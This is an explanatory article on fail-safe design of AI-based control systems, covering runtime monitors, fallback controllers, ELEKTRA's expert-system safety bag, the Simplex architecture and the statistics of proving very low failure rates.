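# Fail-safe design of AI-based control systems: separate monitors, fallback controllers and the evidence that they work

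## What does it mean for a controller with learned parts to fail safely?

A control system reads its sensors, computes a command and sends it to a motor, a brake or a rudder, often many times a second. In an AI-based control system, a learned component does part of that computation. Its behaviour comes from training data or from adaptation during use, rather than from rules that its designers wrote. Designers of a fail-safe system assume that this component will sometimes go wrong, and they arrange the rest of the system so that its errors do not cause a disaster. Usually, a separate monitor checks the component's behaviour, and a simpler controller takes over when that behaviour fails the monitor's checks.

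The idea predates modern machine learning. Railway engineers used a version of it in the 1980s, and designers have since applied it to aircraft, cars, spacecraft and walking robots.

### Stopping, carrying on and slowing down

In the narrow sense, a fail-safe system moves to a safe state when something breaks. A safe state is one the system can stay in without causing harm. Trains are the standard example. If a train's control equipment fails, the brakes go on, and a train stopped on a protected line endangers almost nobody.

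An aircraft in cruise cannot stop, so if a flight-control computer fails, something else has to fly it until it lands. Engineers call a system that can do this fail-operational. Graceful degradation, in which a system does less but still does it safely, lies between stopping and fail-operational behaviour. For example, a car that loses one of its sensors may slow down, leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead and continue its journey.

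The term "fail-safe" is used inconsistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) found that publications on automated driving often use "fail-safe", "fail-operational" and "fail-degraded" but seldom define them, and that most automotive safety standards don't define them either. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, treats "graceful degradation" and "fail-safe" as the same thing. In aviation, "fail-safe" has a broader meaning. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American regulator's guidance for makers of large aircraft, instructs designers to assume that any single element may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. Backup systems, physical separation and warnings to the crew all help to achieve this. An airliner that flies on after losing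 an engine is fail-safe in this sense, although under the narrower definition it is fail-operational.

The aviation meaning of "fail-safe" suits AI-based controllers best because it leaves open whether the vehicle should stop, slow down or continue. It requires only that no error in the learned component can cause a catastrophe by itself.

### One control cycle

The system divides the work among three parts. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for control engineers, illustrates this division with a car heading for a wall. Suppose, in round numbers, that the car travels at 20 metres per second, its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, and its computer runs ten cycles a second.

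A cycle begins when a sensor measures the distance to the wall, here 40 metres. The primary controller, which is capable but unproven and may be a neural network, uses that reading to compute a command, such as "hold this speed". Before the command reaches the wheels, the monitor calculates whether the car could still stop in time after obeying it for one more cycle. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, which here is 25 metres. The car would travel 2 metres during the cycle and have 38 metres left in which to stop, so the monitor passes the command through unchanged.

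Seven cycles later the wall is 26 metres away and the primary controller still commands the car to hold its speed. Another cycle at that speed would leave 24 metres, one less than the car needs to stop. The monitor now blocks the command, and the fallback controller, which in this example only brakes as hard as it can, issues a braking command instead. The car stops a metre short of the wall. The condition that triggered the change, "stopping distance would exceed the remaining distance", is the switching rule.

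The example also shows why the monitor has to look ahead, since by the time a rule is broken the car has already crashed. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the system can keep obeying the rules. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, so it is in the constraint set, but it cannot stop in time. In their simplest version, with the maximum braking rate set to 1, a car approaching at speed *v* from distance *d* is in the safe set only if *v*² ≤ 2*d*.

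In the tutorial's notation, the protective part takes the state *x* and the desired command *u*<sub>des</sub> and returns the actual command *u*<sub>act</sub>. It must first keep the state within the safety constraints, and then keep *u*<sub>act</sub> as close to *u*<sub>des</sub> as those constraints allow. Some designs therefore adjust an unsafe command slightly, while others hand over entirely to a fallback controller. In both cases, the calculation is the same whether the desired command comes from a human pilot, a neural network or a faulty program, because it doesn't depend on how the primary controller chose that command.

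Engineers in different fields have invented this arrangement several times over, as Hobbs and colleagues remark, and it has collected names accordingly:

- "Safety bag" is the railway term, associated with the ELEKTRA signalling system of the 1980s.
- "Simplex" is the name of an architecture from the 1990s in which a simple controller protects a system run by a complex one.
- "Runtime assurance" is the usual general name in aerospace.
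- "Doer/checker" comes from software engineering.
- "Safety cage" turns up in work on robots and road vehicles.
- "Shield" belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error.

Some of these names imply a switch to another controller and others only a veto or a correction, but all of them describe designs that check the unproven part's commands before they take effect.

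### How learned components go wrong

Engineers can check a conventional program's code line by line against a written specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) observes that for a learned component, the training data are the specification. The data can't include every possible camera image paired with every possible laser scan, so this specification always has gaps. Safety then depends on the component behaving sensibly on inputs that fall between its training examples.

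Learned components become less reliable when their inputs stop resembling the training data, a mismatch known as distribution shift. The training data may have left something out. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a hypothetical driverless train whose obstacle detector finds adults on the track but misses children and unicyclists, because none appeared in training. Developers often train in simulation because dangerous cases are too rare to film, but the simulator may differ from the real world in some way that matters. A change in how often cases occur can also be enough to cause errors. Training tends to lower the average error by tolerating more mistakes on rare cases, so the error rate rises when those cases become common. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed where the patients were mostly veterans or rural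 residents.

A learned component also does not reliably signal when it is given an input it cannot handle. One image classifier told bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background, so it could mistake a dog in snow for a bear. Such a model can give a wrong answer a high confidence score. Developers can calibrate the scores so that answers marked 99 percent certain are right 99 percent of the time, but this holds only on average and for the mix of inputs used in calibration. A high-scoring answer may still be wrong for the particular camera frame that a train's controller must act on.

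A high average accuracy can also hide a consistent failure. In another example from *Planning for Mistakes*, an obstacle detector might be right in 99.99 percent of cases and still miss every wheelchair user. A spare steel axle helps because axles break more or less independently. A trained model, however, usually repeats a mistake whenever the same input recurs, and a second model trained on the same data will often make it too.

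Each command a controller issues changes its next sensor reading, which creates a risk that classifiers do not have. Reinforcement learning can find very effective controllers for complicated machines, but the National Academies warn that these controllers may also behave unstably and crash.

Software does not wear out as mechanical parts do, but Hobbs and colleagues make an exception for intelligent controllers that keep learning while they operate. An adaptive flight controller, for instance, may adjust its internal weights to compensate for a damaged wing. If a faulty sensor or an unusual manoeuvre feeds it misleading errors, the same mechanism can adjust the weights in the wrong direction, leaving the aircraft with a controller that differs from the one engineers tested on the ground.

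### Why testing cannot settle the matter

One way to show that a learned component is safe enough is to test it, and the amount of testing needed depends on the acceptable failure rate. In civil aviation, the FAA requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which it puts at no more than about one in a billion flight hours.

The figure comes from rough estimates made for the Concorde programme in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred potentially catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally, which gave each a limit of one in a billion flight hours. This limit is not excessively strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High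 Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if a single critical system met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of suffering such a failure in that system over a 30-year life, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

Suppose a controller runs for *T* hours without a failure. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of such a run is e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound on λ is the rate at which this probability is 5 percent, because any higher rate would make the failure-free run even less likely. Solving e<sup>−λ*T*</sup> = 0.05 gives λ = ln 20 / *T*, or about 3/*T*. After a thousand failure-free hours, the upper bound is therefore about one failure in 330 hours. Lowering it to one failure in a billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft or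 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. A failure during the test would increase the number of hours needed.

Other analyses reach the same conclusion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) took a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which updates an observer's prior belief on the evidence. They found that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run without failure for any given period should put even odds on its running that long again without failure. Fixing bugs as they appear does not solve the problem either, because the bugs that cause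 frequent failures tend to appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Road vehicles face an easier version of the problem. RAND, an American research institute, asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press account of the study, so showing that self-driving cars match them would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock would need 12.5 years, or about 11 million hours of driving in total. A large commercial fleet could manage that, but the test would expose the public to cars not yet shown to be safe.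 Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles.

Simulated hours cost less than hours on roads or runways, but simulation cannot guarantee that they resemble real ones, and a mismatch between simulator and world is one of the reasons learned components fail. All these calculations also assume that neither the system under test nor its pattern of use changes, a point Strigini stressed in a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Strictly, then, the count of test hours restarts each time the system is retrained, and a controller that learns in operation never completes it.

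Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion requirement did not cover software faults. For conventional flight software, regulators rely instead on a disciplined development process that traces requirements through design to code. Little in a large neural network can be traced this way, and the National Academies report that mathematical methods for proving a network's properties do not scale to that size. Verification then depends on testing, which cannot show that the network meets the one-in-a-billion target.

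### The hope, and what it assumes

If a separate monitor and fallback controller can keep the system safe whatever the primary controller proposes, the safety argument can rest on those two parts, which are small enough for engineers to examine thoroughly. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the proof of safety then gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that developers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof.

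Suppose a learned component issues a dangerous command at most once in 10,000 hours, and a protective system misses at most one dangerous command in 100,000. Multiplying these rates gives at most one accident in a billion hours. By the rule of 3/*T*, testers could support the first figure with 30,000 hours free of dangerous commands and the second with 300,000 trials free of misses. Both tests are feasible, unlike the three billion hours needed to support the accident rate directly.

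In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood programs, but they knew of no problem for which this was yet possible. Hobbs and colleagues are more hopeful, but they present runtime assurance as an addition to some confidence in the primary controller, not a substitute for it. Runtime assurance also adds parts that cost money, need certifying and can break. Hobbs and colleagues advise using a simple controller alone if it can do the whole job.

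The argument also depends on three conditions. The first is that the monitor can detect a failure in time for the fallback to work. Checking a learned component's output directly is usually hard, because a part that could compute the right answer would make the learned one unnecessary. Designers therefore look for indirect signs of failure. In *Planning for Mistakes*, a gyroscope detects when a train is leaning dangerously in a curve, whatever the speed controller has computed. The National Academies found that when a monitor has to recognise unfamiliar inputs, its validity depends on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment.

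A safe fallback must also exist. Ground vehicles can stop, fixed-wing aircraft can circle and spacecraft can settle into a safe orbit, but whether these fallbacks are safe depends on the surroundings. A car stopped on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights flashing has reached what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) found it unclear whether the term also covers a car stopped in a live traffic lane.

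Finally, the protection has to be independent of what it protects against. The multiplication above is valid only if the monitor's misses are unrelated to the learned component's errors. If one dangerous command in a hundred arises in fog that blinds both, the accident rate is at least one in a million hours, a thousand times the calculated rate. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The FAA counts failures as a single failure unless the designer can show that they are independent, and it allows no single failure to be catastrophic. A designer who lets the monitor share a camera with the learned component therefore cannot claim the monitor as a second protection when the camera fails.

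## How did the first AI-based designs separate control from safety?

In 1985 Alcatel Austria, then part of ITT, began to develop a railway interlocking called ELEKTRA. An interlocking controls the signals and the points (the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another) so that a signaller can't set up a collision. It lets a signal turn green only when the track ahead is clear, the points are locked in position and no conflicting route is open. Older interlockings enforced these conditions with mechanical levers or electrical relays, but ELEKTRA used software, so its designers had to plan for software errors.

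ELEKTRA's designers built two channels with different programs, a strategy known as design diversity. Kantz and Koza (1995), in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, report that the first installation went into operation in 1989 and that about 15 were running six years later.

### One command, two channels

Suppose a signaller asks for a route that will bring an arriving train to platform 3. The request goes to the logic channel, a conventional program that runs the station. The program works out which points the route needs, checks that they aren't reserved for another route, and prepares the commands to move the points, lock them and turn the entrance signal green.

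Before these commands reach the track, the safety channel, or "safety bag", checks them against its own record of the station. Suppose that, because of a programming error, the logic channel no longer registers a wagon standing at platform 3 and commands a green signal for a train to enter that platform. One of the safety channel's conditions is that no signal may turn green for an occupied section of track, so it blocks the command. The signal stays red and the train waits outside the station.

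The safety channel doesn't choose routes, so it would allow the logic channel to send the train on a pointless detour over clear track. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, later adopted the safety bag as a recognised technique and similarly described its job as keeping the main computer's actions safe, whether or not they are correct.

ELEKTRA also runs each program on three computers, so that two working computers can outvote a faulty one, which can rejoin later without a shutdown. This protects against hardware faults and keeps trains moving. It does not protect against programming errors, because all three copies of a program contain the same error, so the designers needed a second, different program.

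Other railway engineers used diversity without a safety bag. *Tolerance of Design Faults*, by Powell, Arlat and colleagues, describes the interlocking at Rome's Termini station, for which separate teams wrote three versions of the application in dissimilar languages. All three versions decide the same question, and the system follows the majority. ELEKTRA's two channels, by contrast, have different jobs, so the safety channel can leave out everything that matters only for running the station well.

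### Programs and rules

The logic channel is a procedural program, a series of steps the computer carries out in order. The safety channel is an expert system, the leading commercial form of artificial intelligence in the 1980s. An expert system stores facts and if-then rules, and applies the rules that match the facts.

*Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) specified this safety module for ELEKTRA. When the paper was presented at a conference in 1986, a complete prototype was being built in OPS83, an AI language for rule-based programs. The prototype was to contain roughly 100 to 200 safety conditions, each written as a rule.

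The two styles were kept different so that the people writing in them would be less likely to make the same mistake. A programmer writing a procedural program has to decide what the computer should do next, and can forget a step or put two steps in the wrong order. Safety rules state what must never be true of the station, so the person writing them can work from the railway's regulations without thinking about the order of operations. Both people can still misunderstand the regulations in the same way.

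Rules also made speed a problem. In *The Challenge of Real-time Process Control*, Barachini and Theuretzbacher (1988) complained that most of the AI languages they had examined could not handle time-critical problems efficiently. They wrote a new language, PAMELA, which Alcatel was using for an expert system with hundreds of rules to monitor railway stations. This system was evidently the successor to the OPS83 prototype.

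Interrupts were one of the problems the designers had to solve. A train may enter a section while the expert system is still matching its rules against the facts. Suppose a new fact should trigger twelve rule matches, and the system has found six when an interrupt deletes the fact. The deletion removes those six, but the system then resumes where it left off and adds the other six, which depend on a fact that no longer exists. PAMELA avoids this by completing each change to the facts before starting the next. Changes that arrive meanwhile wait in a queue, ordered by priority. For alarms it has special rules, called demons, that fire as soon as they match, even while another rule is running. That rule may then be relying on a fact that the demon has just altered. PAMELA has functions to check for this, but the programmer has to remember to use them.

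On a standard test problem about a monkey trying to reach bananas, PAMELA's best version ran about twice as fast as OPS83, but its running time still varied with the facts in memory. One optimisation, which merged similar tests, saved time in a small example if 10 percent of the candidate combinations matched but added time if 50 percent did. For a monitor, this variation matters more than average speed, because a late answer is likely when a station is busy. A late answer from a railway's safety channel keeps a train at a red signal for longer, while in a flight-control system it could come too late to be of use.

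### The expert system as monitor

In ELEKTRA, the AI monitored an ordinary program. People who discuss fail-safe AI now usually have the reverse arrangement in mind.

Several features of railways made this acceptable. An engineer could read each rule, compare it with the regulations and add one that was missing. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, points out that interlocking depends on binary values, such as a signal being on or off, so two channels can compare results without discrepancies from rounding. Bishop also counts railway interlocking among applications with well-established requirements.

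Above all, there was a safe state. If the expert system wrongly blocked a command, a train was late. If it wrongly passed one, an accident could follow only if the logic channel had made a dangerous mistake at the same moment. Bishop's figures show how much a safe state is worth. Suppose each program has a 90 percent chance of containing no faults. Two programs that stop the system whenever they disagree are unsafe only if both are faulty, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Three programs that must keep the system running by majority vote need at least two fault-free members, and the chance of falling short is 2.8 percent. The pair is nearly three times safer with one program fewer, because it is allowed to stop. (The calculation assumes that faults in different programs are unrelated, which is often untrue.)

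Even explicit rules were not easy to verify, because the combined effect of hundreds of rules may be unclear even when each rule is clear by itself. Rushby and Crow (1990) studied a prototype for NASA's Manned Maneuvering Unit, a jet-propelled backpack for astronauts, in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*. They had to examine what programs in such a rule language mean before they could address proving safety properties.

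A trained network in the safety channel would be much harder to justify, because it contains no list of conditions that an engineer could compare with the regulations, and retraining it to correct its output in one case may change its outputs in others.

Explicit rules also cannot always protect a system that gets its facts from a neural network. The rule "never drive into a person" is as easy to write down as any of ELEKTRA's rules. But on a railway, dedicated track equipment detects whether a section is occupied, whereas a self-driving car relies on a trained image recogniser to detect a person in the road. If the recogniser misses the person, the rule is not triggered. ELEKTRA's design therefore carries over best to systems in which the learned component chooses the actions and simple, trustworthy sensors supply the facts for the rules.

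### What the service record can show

ELEKTRA stayed in use for a long time. In January 2002, Alcatel delivered one with 188 points to the marshalling yard at Wels and called it the largest electronic interlocking in operation in Austria (Progressive Railroading, *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system*, 2002). Thales later took over the business, and its product page *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90* offers ELEKTRA with "two different software channels" for interlockings of any size. The page does not specify whether one of the channels is still an expert system.

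This history is good evidence that the arrangement is practical. A safety channel that often blocked valid commands would stop traffic at a busy station, and a railway would be unlikely to keep buying it.

This operating record is much weaker evidence of safety. If all 15 installations had been running since 1989, they would have accumulated about 90 years of operation, or 790,000 hours, by mid-1995. Even if none had failed dangerously in that time, the 3/*T* rule would give a 95 percent upper bound of one dangerous failure in about 260,000 hours. Thales advertises ELEKTRA at SIL 4, the highest safety level in the European railway standards, which allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Evidence for such a low rate has to come mostly from the design and from how engineers developed and checked it.

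A count of installations also can't separate the contribution of the safety channel from that of the logic channel. If the logic channel never issued a dangerous command, the safety channel's expert system had nothing to block, and years without accidents are little evidence that it would have blocked such a command. Counts of how many commands the safety channel blocked, and how many of those were dangerous, would be more informative. Powell and colleagues consider field data more significant than experiments or models, but they found few analyses of such data for any system that tolerates design faults, because the relevant events are so rare that collecting enough data takes many years.

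### Shutdown systems and safety kernels

Nuclear engineers had separated control from safety without any AI. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2012) explains that Canadian regulations require a plant's safety systems to be completely separate from the reactor's control systems, and the safety systems to be as isolated as possible from each other. The Darlington station in Ontario has two such safety systems. Bishop adds that in Canada's CANDU reactors, two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so the computer systems don't need to agree or vote.

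The main benefit of separation is that the safety system is smaller and so easier to verify. Darlington's safety systems had tens of thousands of lines of code, while its control system had hundreds of thousands. Wassyng and colleagues argue that the difficulty of verification grows exponentially with size, so a program ten times as long is far more than ten times as hard to check. They explain that dividing a program into modules does not bring the same benefit, because it makes the parts simpler but moves the complexity into the connections between them. A separate shutdown system avoids this because it has almost no connection to the control system. By 2012, however, manufacturers were pressing regulators to relax the separation.

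Computer security offered a different model, the security kernel, which is a small program that every request for data has to pass through. If the kernel is correct, impossible to bypass and protected against tampering, the rest of the software doesn't have to be trusted. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, asked whether the same structure could guarantee safety. *Kernels for Safety?* (Rushby, 1989) concludes that it can rule out certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not, but not faults of omission, in which it fails to do something it should. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) explains that a kernel can influence the software above it only by withholding facilities. For example, a kernel can ensure that a weapon goes through "ready, aim, fire" in that order, but it can't make the aiming program aim well.

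A safe default can turn many omissions into harmless delays. Rushby takes an example from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of software safety. A reactor protection program compares readings such as temperature and pressure with their limits, marks those outside the limits as "tripped", and shuts the reactor down if certain combinations have tripped. The obvious program starts with every reading marked as normal, so if it stalls halfway, it may never examine the reading that should have caused a shutdown. Leveson's version starts with every reading marked as tripped and clears each one only after finding it within its limit. If it stalls, the reactor shuts down unnecessarily, which costs money but harms nobody. ELEKTRA's red signal is also a safe default.

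Aircraft have no such default, so even if a kernel blocked every dangerous rudder command, someone or something would still have to fly the aeroplane. The Simplex architecture added a second controller to do this.

Reactor shutdown systems and security kernels were in real use, but safety kernels mostly remained a research topic. Leveson had proposed a "safety executive", a supervisory program that would check for unsafe conditions and start recovery. In *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, Wika and Knight of the University of Virginia designed a kernel that would enforce safety policies whatever the application programs did, so that engineers could verify the kernel instead of a large body of application software. Other researchers demonstrated the feasibility of Rushby's version of the safety kernel in the mid-1990s.

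### Proposals for medicine and flight

These ideas reached AI researchers as expert systems were moving into risky work. In a 1988 workshop paper, *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Rushby argued that for many of these systems the important question before deployment was "how badly can it fail?" rather than how well they worked.

John Fox, who developed medical expert systems at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, used the safety bag as a model for them. One part of the system would recommend a treatment, and a separate set of safety rules would check the recommendation for hazards, such as a drug that worsens the side effects of another. Both the adviser and the monitor would be AI. Fox and Subrata Das developed the approach in their book *Safe and Sound* (2000), but as a general safety layer it remained a research design. Medicine also lacks the two things that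 helped ELEKTRA most, because doctors have no rulebook as complete as a railway's, and withholding a treatment can harm the patient just as giving the wrong one can.

In *Toward Intelligent Flight Control* (1993), the Princeton engineer Robert Stengel proposed an aircraft control hierarchy modelled on human thought. It distinguishes declarative functions, such as planning a mission or diagnosing a fault, from procedural skills, such as navigation, and from reflexes that steady the aircraft many times a second. Expert systems, conventional algorithms and neural networks would work together across these levels. The paper presents concepts, and no aircraft flew with the whole hierarchy. The levels divide the work of flying by the kind of thinking it needs, whereas ELEKTRA's channels divide authority so that one can veto the other.

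Stengel saw the danger in letting a flight controller learn. A system learns only from error or incomplete knowledge, so a controller that learns in the air has to make some of its mistakes there. If it adapts too quickly, it may respond to a gust of wind as if the aircraft itself had changed. Stengel therefore thought learning in flight was not always necessary or even desirable, and suggested that a computer might instead learn on the ground by reviewing past flights. Stengel also lists as an open question when a machine may acceptably be wrong, "e.g., during learning", and answers that it depends on the application and the mission.

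## How does a simple controller contain a complex one?

The Simplex architecture began as a way to change a factory's control software without stopping the factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that had found a way to raise the yield and quality of a manufacturing process. The improvement needed only minor changes to the control program, but the technician who wrote it had left, and the last attempt to change it had shut down the process and cost thousands of dollars. The line manager persuaded the company not to try again.

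Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute wanted engineers to be able to install new software on a running system without risking the plant if the software was faulty. The complex part of their design was ordinary software, in which they expected programming errors, bad models of the plant and missed deadlines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) also gives safe testing and online updates as the original purpose, and protection against learned components as a later use. By 2001, however, Sha listed neural networks among the hard-to-verify techniques that the complex part might contain, according to Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, where Sha set out the theory.

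### The upgrade paradox

Plants where a failure was unacceptable already ran one program on several computers and followed the majority, as ELEKTRA did. This arrangement makes upgrades either useless or dangerous, a problem Sha and colleagues called the upgrade paradox. If engineers install a new program on one computer of three, the two old copies outvote it, and the plant runs as before however good the new program is. If they install it on two, the new program controls the plant even when it has a bug.

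The paradox arises because the computers have to agree on every output. Simplex requires only that each controller keep the plant within the same stated conditions, and they can do so in different ways. Sha and colleagues called this analytic redundancy. One of their examples is the oxygen mask in an airliner, which is a poor replacement for a pressurised cabin but keeps the passengers alive. Similarly, a fallback controller can be much cruder than the controller it backs up.

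In the version with three computers, one leads and controls the plant while the others monitor the plant's behavior. If most of them find that the leader has broken the conditions, they remove it and another takes over. Sha and colleagues proved that this happens within two sampling periods of the slowest computer, counted from when the violation becomes detectable. If that computer reads its sensors every 20 milliseconds, the leader loses control within 40 milliseconds of that point.

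Engineers install a new program in stages. At first it receives live sensor readings and computes commands, which the system monitors but does not send to the plant. Once the commands have settled, the system switches from the old program's output to the new one's. If the plant would be unsafe when its controller stops, engineers also add a "safety unit" that contains a trusted controller. The new program can communicate with the outside only through this unit, so it cannot directly control a valve or a motor. It could still use up the processor's time if it got stuck in an endless loop, and one remedy is to give the safety unit a higher priority.

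In a later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha reduced what engineers must verify to three properties. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switching software. The simple controller must always run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed.

### Complexity against effort

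Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that design diversity makes software more robust, using a simple model built on three postulates. Complexity breeds bugs. The last bugs in a program are much harder to find than the first. And budgets are finite, so several versions have to share the effort that one version would have received. A formula that fits these postulates is

*R* = e<sup>−*kCt*/*E*</sup>

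where *R* is the probability that a program runs for a time *t* without failing, *C* is its logical complexity (roughly, how many cases someone must check to verify it), *E* is the effort spent on it and *k* is a constant. Only the ratio of complexity to effort matters, so making a program ten times simpler improves it as much as spending ten times the effort on it.

With *k* = *t* = 1, a complexity of 10 and a total effort of 10, a single version has a reliability of e<sup>−1</sup>, or 0.37. If three teams each write a version with a third of the effort, each version has a reliability of e<sup>−3</sup>, about 0.05. A majority vote succeeds when at least two versions work, which has a probability of 3*R*² − 2*R*³, here about 0.007. If half the effort goes into a fallback controller of complexity 1 instead, the fallback has a reliability of e<sup>−1/5</sup>, or 0.82. The primary controller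 gets the other half of the effort, so its reliability drops from 0.37 to 0.14, but its failures do no harm as long as the fallback works.

That last clause assumes that the fallback is good enough by itself. The University of Illinois lecture *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which uses Sha's slides, gives the example of power steering. When the power fails, a mechanical linkage still turns the wheels, and the driver only has to push harder. The result also assumes a perfect switch, which lets the fallback and primary controller together reach 0.84. If the switch worked nine times in ten when needed, they would reach 0.77, and if it worked half the time, they would reach 0.49.

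A total effort of 10 describes very bad software, and nobody would put a controller with a reliability of 0.37 in charge of anything dangerous. The comparison changes when the same formula has a hundred times the effort to work with:

| Design | Total effort 10 | Total effort 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One version of complexity 10 | 0.37 | 0.990 |
| Three versions of complexity 10 and a majority vote | 0.007 | 0.9974 |
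| Fallback of complexity 1 alone, with half the effort | 0.82 | 0.9980 |
| The same fallback behind a primary controller of complexity 10 | 0.84 | 0.99996 |

Voting becomes more reliable than the single version at a total effort of about 220, and more reliable than the fallback alone beyond about 1,300. The Simplex pair remains the most reliable, but mostly because the calculation treats the faults of its two controllers as independent. If the fallback failed only when the primary controller had failed too, the pair would be no more reliable than the fallback alone, and its failure probability would be 0.2 percent instead of 0.004 percent. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes such correlated faults as common in learned components.

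The length of the mission also matters. An exercise in the University of Illinois lecture uses a component that fails on average once in ten years. Over one year, three full copies with voting have a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.90 for a single copy. Over 15 years, the three copies are less reliable than one, at 0.13 compared with 0.22, because most of them have probably failed by then. A single component with a backup a tenth as complex still has a reliability of about 0.89 after 15 years.

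The formula is a simple one that satisfies the postulates, and neither *k* nor *C* has been measured for a real controller. It can show why designers should prefer a simple fallback to a third complex version, but it cannot predict an accident rate.

### Judging a command by where it leads

Sha illustrates the principle with a program that sorts lists using a fast method, with bubble sort as a fallback. Bubble sort is slower, but it is simple and therefore easier to verify. A small verified program lets the fast method rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in one pass that they are in order. If the check fails or the fast method takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The list is therefore always sorted correctly, whatever is wrong with the fast method.

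An aircraft's rudder command cannot be checked this way, because nobody can establish in one pass that it is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the command leads to. If it could, the command is safe to carry out even though its quality is unknown. The monitor therefore rejects a command that might lead to instability and gives every other command "the benefit of doubt", in Sha's words.

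Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. In Sha's interpretation, the normal controller should keep the 777 within the range of conditions that the older control laws can handle.

### Deriving the recovery region

The monitor needs an exact description of the recovery region, the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the plant safe. For a linear plant, engineers can calculate this region in advance.

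The state *x* is the list of numbers that describe the plant at one moment, such as the position and speed of a cart. In a linear plant, the state changes at the rate *ẋ* = *Ax* + *Bu*, where *u* is the command and the matrices *A* and *B* describe the plant. The fallback controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix *K* to get its command, *u* = *Kx*. Substituting gives *ẋ* = (*A* + *BK*)*x*, so the plant's future under the fallback depends only on its present state.

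The next step is to find a quantity that shrinks whenever the fallback is running. Engineers use *V* = *x*<sup>T</sup>*Px*, called a Lyapunov function, where *P* is a matrix that makes *V* positive everywhere except at the target state. Its rate of change is *x*<sup>T</sup>[(*A* + *BK*)<sup>T</sup>*P* + *P*(*A* + *BK*)]*x*. If *P* makes this negative for every *x* other than zero, *V* always falls under the fallback. The states with *V* ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each number in *x*. The plant can't leave the ellipsoid unless *V* rises above 1, so any state that starts inside stays inside and moves towards the target.

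The ellipsoid must also lie within the safety limits. Each limit has the form *a*<sup>T</sup>*x* ≤ 1, where *a* is a list of fixed numbers, and together the limits enclose a flat-sided region of admissible states. The largest value of *a*<sup>T</sup>*x* in the ellipsoid is √(*a*<sup>T</sup>*P*<sup>−1</sup>*a*), because stretching the ellipsoid into a sphere of radius 1 turns *a* into a vector of that length. The whole ellipsoid therefore satisfies the limit if and only if *a*<sup>T</sup>*P*<sup>−1</sup>*a* ≤ 1, and the designer repeats this test for every limit.

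For example, suppose a cart on a rail is *x*<sub>1</sub> metres from the centre and moving at *x*<sub>2</sub> metres per second, with a motor that sets its acceleration *u*. The fallback applies *u* = −2*x*<sub>1</sub> − 2*x*<sub>2</sub>, which pulls the cart towards the centre and damps its motion. The quantity 4*x*<sub>1</sub>² + 2*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>² then changes at the rate −4*x*<sub>1</sub>² − 2*x*<sub>2</sub>², so it always falls. If the cart must stay within 1 metre of the centre and below 1 metre per second, the test allows this quantity to be at most 0.75. Dividing the quantity by 0.75 puts the test in the form *V* ≤ 1. The allowed states form an ellipse that touches the speed limit but reaches only half a metre from the centre.

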